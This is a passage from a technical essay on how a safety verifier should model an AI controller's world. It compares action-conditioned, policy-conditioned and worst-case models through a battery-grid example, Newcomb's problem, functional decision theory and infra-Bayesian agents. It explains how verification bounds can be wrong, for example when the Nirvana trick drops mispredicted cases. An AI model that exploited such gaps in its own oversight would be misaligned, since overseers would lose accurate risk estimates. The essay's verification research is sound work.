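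Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also use a single distribution, but they choose the hypotheses so that the agent is among them. They call each hypothesis a "universe" because it covers both the agent and its surroundings. The weighted mixture of universes forecasts the agent's next action and what would follow each action. One version of the agent plans ahead without limit, using only the forecasts of what follows. Another plans a fixed number of steps ahead, then relies on the forecast of its own actions.

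Both versions treat their actions as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues considered using do(a), which would change the weights of the universes only in response to percepts. They decided against it partly because evidential reasoning allows new kinds of cooperation between similar agents, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

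Their basic theorem is that if the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent, its forecasts of both actions and percepts converge to the truth with probability one. To meet this condition for a very broad class of universes, they use reflective oracles or a similar construction of their own, so the general result describes ideal agents that nobody could build. The total expected error over unlimited time is also limited, to at most 1,000 bits for a true universe of weight 2^(−1000). A safety engineer would want a stronger guarantee, since 1,000 bits is enough for about a hundred blackouts that were certain to happen and that the model had each rated at one in a thousand.

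The paper's best argument for a joint model is that an AI and parts of its environment can share an origin. Suppose a battery controller and the software that schedules the power stations each take 1,000 bits to describe, but share 900 of those bits because both come from one base model. Describing them together takes about 1,100 bits instead of 2,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives the pair roughly 2⁹⁰⁰ times the weight it would have if the two were independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always links policies to environments in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

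They also prove that joint modelling doesn't change what an agent does if its initial beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent. So keeping the policy out of the world model loses information only where the AI's design is evidence about its surroundings. Shared software is a realistic example, but a verifier that knows about it can write it into the world model directly.

### Actions the model is sure the agent will not take

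A joint model is least reliable about actions that it predicts the agent will never take. If it predicts with certainty that the careful controller never charges a strained grid, then P(charge | h) is zero, and the probability of a blackout given charging is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring every possible history to have a probability above zero, and they note that including one completely random universe is enough. The answer is then always defined, but it may not be sensible. Suppose every other universe rules out charging when the grid is strained. Conditioning on charging then eliminates all of them and leaves only the random universe, where the grid's next condition is equally likely to be normal, strained or blackout. The model therefore gives charging a one in three risk of blackout, however much it has learned about real grids.

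Small probabilities that come from realistic causes can mislead in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it is nearly always malfunctioning when it turns right. If that expectation is the reason it always turns left, its reasoning has gone wrong, and its experience will never reveal the mistake. The convergence theorem doesn't help, because it covers only what the agent does and sees. Meulemans and colleagues discuss an agent that believes any departure from its current policy would be disastrous. It never departs from the policy, so nothing it observes contradicts the belief.

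Agents that reason by proof have a stranger version of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine one that can take $5 or $10 and receives whatever it takes. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" had a short enough proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the first because the agent gets the $5 it takes, and the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Löb's theorem says that when a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

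A verifier that analyzes the controller and the grid together could get similarly empty results. If it proved that the careful controller never charges a strained grid, it could also prove that whenever this controller does charge one, no blackout follows.

These errors don't affect the verdict on the careful controller, which never uses that entry. They matter when the verifier has to work out what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. For example, the sample specification in the original Safeguarded AI thesis compares the controller with one that does nothing, and a controller that is always busy may never do nothing. The same difficulty arises when engineers want to know whether it would be safer for a backup system to take over. An action-conditioned model has a separate entry for each action, however rarely the current policy takes it. Someone still has to find the right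 number for that entry, but that number doesn't depend on which actions the policy tends to take.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss making the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. If the careful controller charged a strained grid 1% of the time, its three-step risk would rise from 0.0036 to about 0.0039, which is still within the limit, and the model would slowly collect real data about charging. The data can mislead, though, when others react to the agent's usual behavior. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would treat it as a freak event, but the applicant would not get the job if it stole regularly.

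### Whether a person can predict their own choice

Philosophers have argued for decades about a related question, which is whether people who are deciding what to do should assign probabilities to their own options. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that they should not. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), sets out two of their arguments and then criticises them.

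One argument assumes that the bets a person would accept reveal their probabilities. Suppose Ann values an evening at a concert £10 more than an evening at home. A betting slip costs £1 and pays £4 if she stays at home. Buying it and staying in would gain her £3, which doesn't make up for missing the concert, so she declines. Ten slips at the same odds would gain her £30, so she buys them and stays in. Her answer changes with the amount she can win, even though the odds are the same, because she decides whether she stays at home. Her bets therefore don't reveal how likely she thought she was to stay in.

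The natural answer is that the measurement is faulty. Accepting the bet changes Ann's choice, so the bet can't measure how confident she was beforehand, but she may still have been confident. Similarly, water has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and makes the reading useless. Hájek rejects the betting argument and several others in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Levi replied to Rabinowicz and continued to defend the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

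The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless. Ann's 70% confidence that she will go to the concert doesn't make the concert any better, so it should play no part in her decision. The planning agent of Meulemans and colleagues partly supports this, because it ignores its self-forecast when it compares actions. But it needs the probability of each action to work out what that action indicates about the world, because that probability is the denominator in the formula for P(o | h, a). Hájek argues more generally that if people had no probabilities for their own options, the usual definition of conditional probability and much of decision theory would have problems whenever anyone deliberated.

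James Joyce also holds that people can have these probabilities, but he thinks Ann need not base hers on evidence such as her past behavior, because her decision will make the belief true. Liu and Price (2018) argue that this view is effectively Spohn and Levi's thesis under a new name. They attribute what is right in both views to how people normally answer questions about their own minds. When Ann asks herself whether she will go, she thinks about the concert, not her past attendance. Vavova argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, which concerns whether people can rationally take evidence about their likely choices into account while deliberating.

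The disagreement seems narrower than the titles suggest. Both sides can accept that Ann's friends may predict what she will do, and that she may predict what she will do next year. They dispute the status of a probability that she could make true or false by deciding.

### The verifier's position

A verifier is like Ann's friends. It could bet on the controller's next action as any spectator could, because its bet would not change what the controller does. It also has better evidence than a spectator, because it can compute π(a | h) from the code. So the betting argument gives a verifier no reason to avoid predicting the AI.

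A claim in Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) comes closer to the verifier's situation. The claim is that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its circumstances, and even if the agent never chooses at random. For a program without randomness, this is true only in a limited sense. A verifier that runs a copy of the code on a given history will get the action that the original would take. The prediction can fail if it becomes part of the history, as when a controller reads the forecast of its own action and then does something else.

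Demski and Garrabrant concede that an outside observer always has a dualistic perspective. Anyone who can consider putting a different agent into the same situation has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent goes. They call this division "most of the work", and a verifier gets it with almost no effort because engineers give it the policy as a separate file. Orseau and Ring reach a similar position from the opposite direction. In their theory, only the writer of the agent's initial program makes a real choice, and they evaluate each program by its consequences without asking how it reasons about itself.

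The verifier can accept that the AI is a physical process and still describe it separately. The policy's code gives the verifier exact probabilities for the actions, which a model trained to predict actions and observations together could only estimate. The separate description fails if the code in the file does not determine the machine's behavior, for example after a power surge alters its memory, or if the surroundings respond to the code itself.

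The philosophical dispute does apply to an AI that verifies itself. If a controller had to estimate how likely it was to charge before deciding whether charging was safe, the estimate would depend on a decision it had not yet made. An action-conditioned check does not require this estimate, because the risk of charging does not depend on how likely the controller is to charge.

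## The case for making the whole policy the input

The risk of charging can depend on how likely the controller is to charge if somebody else has estimated that likelihood and prepared for it, as the grid's operators did when they cut their reserves. A policy-conditioned world model allows for such responses by taking the whole policy as an input:

P(o | h, a, π)

is the probability of observing o next, given the history h and the current action a, when the AI runs policy π. The policy still comes from outside the model, so nobody has to predict it.

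### A world that responds to the policy

To find the probability of a run, the verifier multiplies policy and model together as before:

P(run) = π(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₁ | h₁, a₁, π) × π(a₂ | h₂) × P(o₂ | h₂, a₂, π) × …

When the whole policy is the input, it affects each step both by choosing the action and by changing what follows from it. In an action-conditioned model, such as those in the survey *World Models* (2026) and in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), the policy only chooses the action.

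For the battery, the risk of a blackout within three steps depends on which policy is running and which one the operators expect.

| Policy running | Operators expect constant charging and keep full reserves | Operators expect careful control and cut reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.0036 | 0.0051 |
| Always charges | 0.036 | 0.051 |

With an action-conditioned model, the verifier compares policies within a single column. But if the operators read the code, changing the policy also changes which column applies, so the verifier should compare a risk of 0.0051 for the careful policy with 0.036 for constant charging. The careful policy is still much safer, but it exceeds the limit of 0.005. The risk is highest, at 0.051, if the operators expect the careful policy and get constant charging.

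The environment can even respond to things the policy never does. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) considers environments that can simulate the agent and react to its hypothetical behavior. For example, the grid's operators might run the controller's code on a simulated power-station failure and set their reserves according to the result. If no power station ever failed, the controller's log would not record the behavior that the operators responded to.

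### Turning the policy into a label

Giving every policy a number and adding that number to the state turns a policy-conditioned model back into an ordinary one. The number stays the same throughout a run, so once the state includes it, the next observation depends only on the state and the action. For a single policy, this means filling in the table for a world that has already responded to that policy. The careful controller's table would have a 0.30 chance that charging strains a normal grid, instead of 0.20, and every verification method described so far would work on it unchanged.

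The storage and data a model needs depend on how many policies it has to cover. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) counts mⁿ deterministic policies for m actions and n states, if the policy depends only on the current state. The battery has two actions and three conditions, so it has eight such policies. With four actions and twenty conditions there are about 1.1 trillion, and there are infinitely many policies that randomise. Each label could need its own table. Data are an even bigger problem than storage, because a run under one policy may reveal little about how the world would respond to another, and a new policy has no runs at all. The same difficulty arises in performative reinforcement learning, which studies environments that change when someone deploys a new policy.

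People rarely respond to every detail of a policy, however. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out that human drivers generally work with simplified models of how a self-driving car behaves. If the grid's operators look only at q, the probability that the controller charges a strained grid, then q can replace the label, and all policies with the same q can share a table. This brings back a screening-off condition in a weaker form:

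P(o | h, a, π) = P(o | h, a, q).

The verifier also needs evidence of what the operators look at. If an operator also noticed how often the controller charges a normal grid, the shared table would be wrong.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a world that responds to a policy is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

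Suppose we intervene on the act, as an action-conditioned model does. The intervention doesn't change the past prediction, so the probability p that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

If we intervene on the policy instead, the prediction changes with it. An agent with a one-boxing policy finds the opaque box full 99% of the time and gets

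0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

on average. An agent with a two-boxing policy finds it full only 1% of the time and gets

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

This result also holds for a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing does better when α × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − α) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is true for any α above 0.5005.

Treating the act as evidence also gives $990,000 and $11,000, because seeing someone take one box suggests that the predictor expected it. In other problems, the two methods give different answers. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumor of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter only if she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or has termites and will not pay. Once she has the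 letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so someone who treats acts as evidence pays. But a policy of paying doesn't make termites any less likely. It only changes when the letter comes, and it costs her $1,000 each time. A verifier should therefore count only what follows from do(π), not everything that the policy's actions would be evidence for.

### The reply from causal decision theory

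Causal decision theorists evaluate a choice by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the method as calculating expected utility with causal probabilities instead of conditional ones. In Newcomb's problem, the method recommends taking both boxes, even though people who take only one usually leave richer.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, answers this objection by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The typical one-boxer left $1,000 behind but had a full box in front of her, while the typical two-boxer took everything available but had an empty one. A forum post, *Why one-box?*, gives a similar defence, in which the best decision can differ from the best decision theory to follow. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also defend two-boxing, but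 they reject the general principle behind the argument that it yields $1,000 more for any fixed prediction, and they reach their conclusion another way. On the causal view, then, the figures of $990,000 and $11,000 show which policy it pays to have when a predictor is about to examine it, but the person standing in front of the boxes is choosing after the prediction has been made.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor doesn't punish any way of reasoning, since it responds only to the choice it expects, and anyone can be a predictable one-boxer. They note that a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the prediction. The second point matters more for verification because it shows that the two sides agree about choices made early enough.

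A verifier decides whether to deploy a policy before the policy acts, and often before the people who will respond to it have formed their expectations. If the operators read the code of whatever controller the engineers install, then installing the careful one causes, in the ordinary sense, the operators to cut their reserves. A causal decision theorist in the verifier's position would also use $990,000 and $11,000, so the verifier doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute.

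There is an exception when the operators set their reserves only once a year, based on the controller in use at the time. If that controller is replaced in March, the reserves won't change until the next review, so the verifier should hold them fixed until then. Verification therefore requires knowing when others make their predictions and what they base them on.

### A node for each decision rule

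A mechanised causal graph records this information. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a second node for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. For a decision, this second node is the decision rule. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules, so if the agent makes only one decision, its policy is the rule for that decision.

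MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, apply the idea to Newcomb's problem. The graph has two routes from the agent's rule to its payoff:

decision rule → decision → payoff

decision rule → predictor's rule → prediction → payoff

In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the decision, so the prediction stays the same and two-boxing comes out ahead. Intervening on the decision rule changes both the prediction and the decision, which favors one-boxing. An action-conditioned model contains only the part of the causal graph that follows from the decision.

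MacDermott and colleagues also describe experiments that would measure each effect. Researchers would measure the effect of an act by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, in a way the predictor could not foresee. They would measure the effect of a decision rule by randomly assigning the rules, which the predictor could then respond to.

An example from Bell and colleagues shows how much the choice of experiment can matter. Suppose a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers don't know which. Careful days will probably have fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys. But once a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Drivers have bullied timid cars in this way in the real world.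 The daily trial measured the effect of careful driving when other drivers didn't know the car's style, but the company needed to know the effect when they did. A better trial would assign whole cities to one style or the other and tell the residents which.

In the games of Hammond and colleagues, whoever responds to the policy is also an agent with a decision rule. Here, an arrow runs from the controller's rule to the grid operators' rule for setting reserves. Hammond and colleagues distinguish "pre-policy" interventions, which the agents learn about before they choose their rules, from "post-policy" interventions, which come too late for them to adapt. The careful controller's risk is 0.0051 if engineers announce it before the operators set their reserves, and 0.0036 if engineers secretly install it afterwards in place of one that always charged.

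Arrows between rules can also form a loop. The controller's designers might choose its rule based on the reserves, while the operators set the reserves based on the rule. There may then be several stable outcomes, so the graph gives a set of answers instead of one. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to hire. There are three kinds of equilibrium, in which the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5. Seeing the worker go to university rules out the first, in which workers never go. Learning that the worker's rule is always to go leaves only the third, so here the verifier learns more from the rule than from the act. If several answers remain even when the rule is known, the verifier must either find out which one will occur or guard against the worst.

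Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are clear, and the agent takes one box if the second is empty and both if it is full. Like the contrary controller, this agent sees the prediction and does the opposite, so no prediction of its choice can be right. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction by making the prediction depend on the decision rule. The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw a full box. The agent would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes one box, and the forecast about the full box is still correct. Such conditional forecasts also work for the contrary battery controller, as described earlier.

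### What else changes when the policy changes

Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, applies similar reasoning to the agent's own choice. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048. It makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7,336. Likewise, an agent that imagines taking both boxes should imagine that the predictor expected it. Their equations give an action for a given observation, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that gives a whole policy, meaning an action for every possible observation.

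An agent of this kind leaves the $1,000 behind even if it can see that the other box is full. Agents that would take both boxes seldom see a full one, though leaving the money looks like a mistake to anyone who starts from the full box. MacDermott and colleagues trace the behavior to updatelessness, which means that the agent evaluates its rule without first taking into account what it has seen. A verifier that adds up the probabilities of complete runs does the same, because it starts from the first history and weights each situation by how often the policy would reach it.

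The verifier may still disagree with the agent about which policy to use. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer threatens to publish information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that the agent will pay, but 0.09% of the time makes that prediction about an agent that would refuse. An agent that would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000. Refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so the functional decision theorist refuses. But if the specification allowed at most a 0.0005 probability of publication, a verifier would reject the refusing policy and accept the one that pays. The verifier and the agent would disagree despite using the same model of the blackmailer, because the specification limits the probability of publication and ignores the cost of preventing it.

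The theory's main weakness is that nobody knows, in general, how to work out what else changes when the decision changes. A function has one output for a given input, so supposing a different output is like supposing a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on its decision function, and say finding such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Imagining that the agent runs a different function doesn't help, because the predictor was studying the original one, and the agent would still have to say how the prediction changes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how such an agent could learn what it needs to know.

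Engineers comparing two controllers can avoid the logical puzzle by replacing one file with another and seeing what happens, but they have to say which replacement they mean. Changing the file on one machine affects the reserves if it happens before the operators' review, but not after. Retraining the controller with a new method could also change every other controller that the company trains that way. An engineer might describe any of these as changing the policy, but they are different interventions, and P(o | h, a, π) has no definite value until somebody chooses one.

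### Learning when the world knows the policy

A policy-conditioned world also causes trouble during training. Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learning in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where the next state and reward can depend on the policy as well as the state and action. They use a common type of learner, which estimates each action's value from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

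In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. A full box is worth 10 and the clear box 5. Taking one box then earns 10x on average, and taking both earns 10x + 5. The policy as a whole earns

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But at every value of x, the learner's experience is that taking both boxes earns 5 more. It takes both more and more often, the predictor fills the box less and less often, and the reward falls towards 5.

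This is an instance of a general theorem. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions it rates highest, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. So convergence in training is no evidence that the resulting policy does well once the world has responded to it.

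The result depends on what the predictor can see. If it predicts the act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't make itself less predictable by randomising, the reward for each act no longer depends on how often the agent chooses it. This makes the problem an ordinary one, in which a learner can find the best policy from actions alone. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can know the probability of each action without knowing which one the program will take.

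Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the policy, goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always chooses the city it currently rates higher, and occasionally tries the other, can't follow this policy, so it keeps changing which city it rates higher. Learners whose probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates can do better. In a variant where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, they reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

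Smoothness isn't always enough, though. When rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy. They proved that a broad class of learners, including the smooth kind, almost surely never settles on it. Their simulations suggest that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors if a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. A policy that keeps changing has no fixed label, so engineers would have to freeze it before verification. They would then have to check it against the world's response to the frozen version, because the learner's experience came from a world that was responding to earlier versions.

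An agent could instead learn the value of whole policies rather than separate actions. Bell and colleagues note that this would avoid the failures in principle, but they leave open whether it is practical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that compares a finite list of candidate policies and picks the one with the best worst-case value. In a Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the clear one, the agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when the accuracy was below that, which is the best policy in each case. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it did not have to learn how the world responds to a policy it had never tried.

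## The case for bounding the world's response instead of predicting it

A policy-conditioned model requires knowing how the world responds to each policy, including policies that nobody has run. A verifier can sometimes manage with much less. If there is a known limit on how bad the grid operators' response to any controller could be, the verifier can assume that worst case instead of predicting what they will do.

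### A set of tables instead of one

The battery's table is an example of a Markov decision process, which lists states and actions and gives the probability of each next state. A robust Markov decision process has a set of such tables and assumes the worst one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the uncertainty set and describes it as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. Researchers usually want the policy with the best worst case. A verifier already has a policy π, so it only needs the worst case for that one:

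worst-case risk of π = the largest value of risk(π, P) for any table P in the set U.

Suppose engineers don't know the exact probability p of a blackout when the battery discharges on a strained grid. The careful policy's risk over three steps is 0.36p, because the grid becomes strained in time to fail with probability 0.36. The policy therefore meets the limit of 0.005 as long as p is at most about 0.0139. If engineers can show only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.02, the worst case is 0.36 × 0.02 = 0.0072, and the policy fails verification. But p may still be 0.01, in which case the verifier has rejected a policy that meets the specification. With an interval from 0.01 to 0.0135, the worst case is 0.0049 and the policy passes.

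### Why the bound covers responses to the policy

Write P(π) for the table of a world that has already responded to policy π, and suppose that P(π) lies somewhere in U. Then

risk(π, P(π)) ≤ the largest risk(π, P) for any P in U ≤ the limit.

The left-hand inequality holds because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value for any member. The verifier checked the right-hand inequality. It fixes the policy before it searches for the worst table, so the table may depend on the policy in any way. For example, the operators could choose the worst response for this controller.

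Aryal and colleagues distinguish their agent from robust Markov decision processes, which typically assume that the environment doesn't depend on the policy. People usually interpret these models this way, but the two inequalities require only that the set contains every response the policy can provoke.

With p back at 0.01, the careful policy stays within its limit as long as the probability that charging strains a normal grid is no more than about 0.29. If the set covers every value from 0.20 to 0.29, the policy passes, and the verifier doesn't need to know whether the operators have read the code. But the bound doesn't cover the earlier example of a cut in reserves, which raised the probability to 0.30, just outside the set.

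Operators may also change their response during a run. Grand-Clément proves that a response that changes with time and history can do no more damage than the worst fixed table, provided that each probability can vary independently within its own range and the policy depends only on the current state. In the battery example, this is because the worst response is always the upper end of each interval, whatever has happened so far.

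Statistical methods can construct the set. If a method's sets contain the true table 99% of the time, the worst-case bound holds at least 99% of the time. But this guarantee assumes that one fixed table generated the data, so a narrow interval based on the old controller's logs may leave out the operators' response to a new controller.

### Responses that cannot all happen at once

Bounding each probability separately can allow a combination that is worse than any that can occur. Suppose a maintenance crew can either service the generators or stand by at the substations. If it services the generators, charging strains a normal grid with probability 0.20 and discharging blacks out a strained one with probability 0.0125. If it stands by, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.01. The careful policy's risk is 0.0045 in the first case and 0.0044 in the second, so it passes either way. But a verifier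 that has only the two intervals must also allow for 0.25 together with 0.0125, which raises the risk to 0.0055, so the policy fails.

Researchers call a set rectangular if each state's probabilities can vary independently of those for other states, and some use a stricter version in which each action's probabilities also vary independently. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) says that letting every state and action vary separately is more conservative, but linking them makes the calculations harder. In an experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), one policy's worst-case reward was 31.51 when states varied independently and 35.63 when the set linked them. With a rectangular set, a verifier can find the worst case by working backwards from the end of the run and picking the worst probabilities for each state in turn. Grand-Clément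 shows that with arbitrary links, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, so no known method does it efficiently for every large model.

Links between states also protect the policy only if the response stays fixed. If the crew can move once it sees the grid's condition, it might stand by while the grid is normal and return to the generators when the grid is strained, which brings the risk back to 0.0055. Grand-Clément proves the general result that once the response can depend on the current state, only the range for each state matters. So a verifier that relies on a link needs evidence that people will stick to one response for the whole run.

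### Kosoy and Appel's worst-case agent

A worst-case bound can be correct and still be a poor guide to choosing a policy. In Newcomb's problem, a set that allows any prediction gives these results:

| Agent's policy | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that maximises its worst case takes both boxes. Its bounds are true, but they depend on pairs of prediction and policy that a reliable predictor would never produce, because the set no longer links what the agent does to what the predictor expects.

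Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel restore this link in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents that cannot fully describe their surroundings. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would give a single probability to everything. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gives the example of a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the odd-numbered ones could be anything. An agent can average over several such hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, and still assume the worst within each. *Crisp Supra Decision Processes* applies the idea to Markov decision processes, so that an agent can leave the detailed dynamics open and still have guarantees.

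These hypotheses normally take actions as inputs, so none of them can directly encode the claim that a predictor will foresee the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel work around this with the "Nirvana trick". They include a branch for each policy the predictor might expect and fix that prediction within the branch. If the agent departs from the predicted policy, it goes to Nirvana, an outcome that ends the history and counts as infinite reward. In the table above, Nirvana replaces the $0 and the $1,001,000. The worst cases become $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

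Nirvana's infinite reward can never be the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case ignores every branch in which the predictor is wrong and doesn't try to reach Nirvana. An agent that averaged over the branches would instead devote itself to defying the predictor. Kosoy argues in the AXRP interview that the assumption is consistent with anything the agent will observe, because the predictor is never wrong.

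In the post *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Kosoy and Appel explain that the reward for reaching Nirvana has to be infinite so that it outweighs whatever the agent loses by being mispredicted. A variant that pays the maximum ordinary reward forever is mathematically neater, but it can fail if the prediction concerns something very unlikely or far in the future. Kosoy and Appel also prove that their general framework chooses the same policies as a direct worst-case comparison over any set of policy-dependent environments, as long as changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. The environments may include predictors that make mistakes, if the hypothesis specifies their error rate.

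Later versions remove the infinite reward. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, departing from the predicted policy is a contradiction with zero probability, so it adds nothing to the agent's expected loss. The post also works through a case in which the method picks the wrong policy. Both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the second one only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Suppose the agent would, but the predictor expects otherwise and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it cannot contradict the prediction, and this branch stays in the worst case. The worst case is then an empty box whatever the agent does, so the method picks the policy that guarantees $1,000. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, enough repetitions expose the false prediction and the method picks the right policy.

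### Why a safety proof cannot use Nirvana

A verifier that used this method unchanged would leave out the cases in which people are wrong about the AI, which can be the most dangerous. The battery's risk was highest, at 0.051, when the operators expected careful control and got constant charging. If the limit were 0.04, the policy that always charges would pass, because the Nirvana trick excludes cases where expectations are wrong and leaves only the risk with correct expectations, which is 0.036. But operators may well have the wrong expectations for a while if engineers replace the controller between reviews.

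The termite problem described earlier shows how a loss can disappear from the calculation. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* includes a branch in which the letter's sender expects the homeowner to refuse, but she would pay. The two policies differ only when the letter arrives, and in that branch it arrives only if the house has termites, which happens 1% of the time. Paying contradicts the prediction, so the calculation leaves out that 1% and its $1,000,000 of damage. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the branch with the correct prediction is worse and determines the result. But if a real sender could make the mistake, a verifier that reported zero loss in the branch with the wrong prediction would be badly wrong.

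A safety proof has to keep the mismatched branches and give them their real risks. If the operators' expectations are wrong with probability at most m, the risk of constant charging is at most

(1 − m) × 0.036 + m × 0.051 = 0.036 + 0.015m,

which meets a limit of 0.04 as long as m is below about 0.27. If nobody can put a bound on m, the verifier has to use 0.051. The difference comes from what each calculation is for. An agent can assume that predictions are correct in order to find a good policy, but a verifier needs evidence for that assumption before it can rely on it.

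### Getting a cautious bound from data

Engineers supplied the intervals described so far. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the set from data, for a guardrail that uses the search mentioned earlier for plausible but pessimistic theories. Each theory of the world starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive.

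One way to bound the probability of harm is to multiply each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the prediction of the theory with the largest product. If the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, a theorem guarantees that this prediction will be at least as high as the true probability of harm after enough data. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an AI that acts on what it has learned doesn't produce independent samples.

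The more general rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. The three theories of the grid from earlier have current probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and they predict blackout risks of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. Suppose they were equally probable before the data came in.

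| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0.02 | None |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.10 | Just under 70% |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.40 | Just under 97% |

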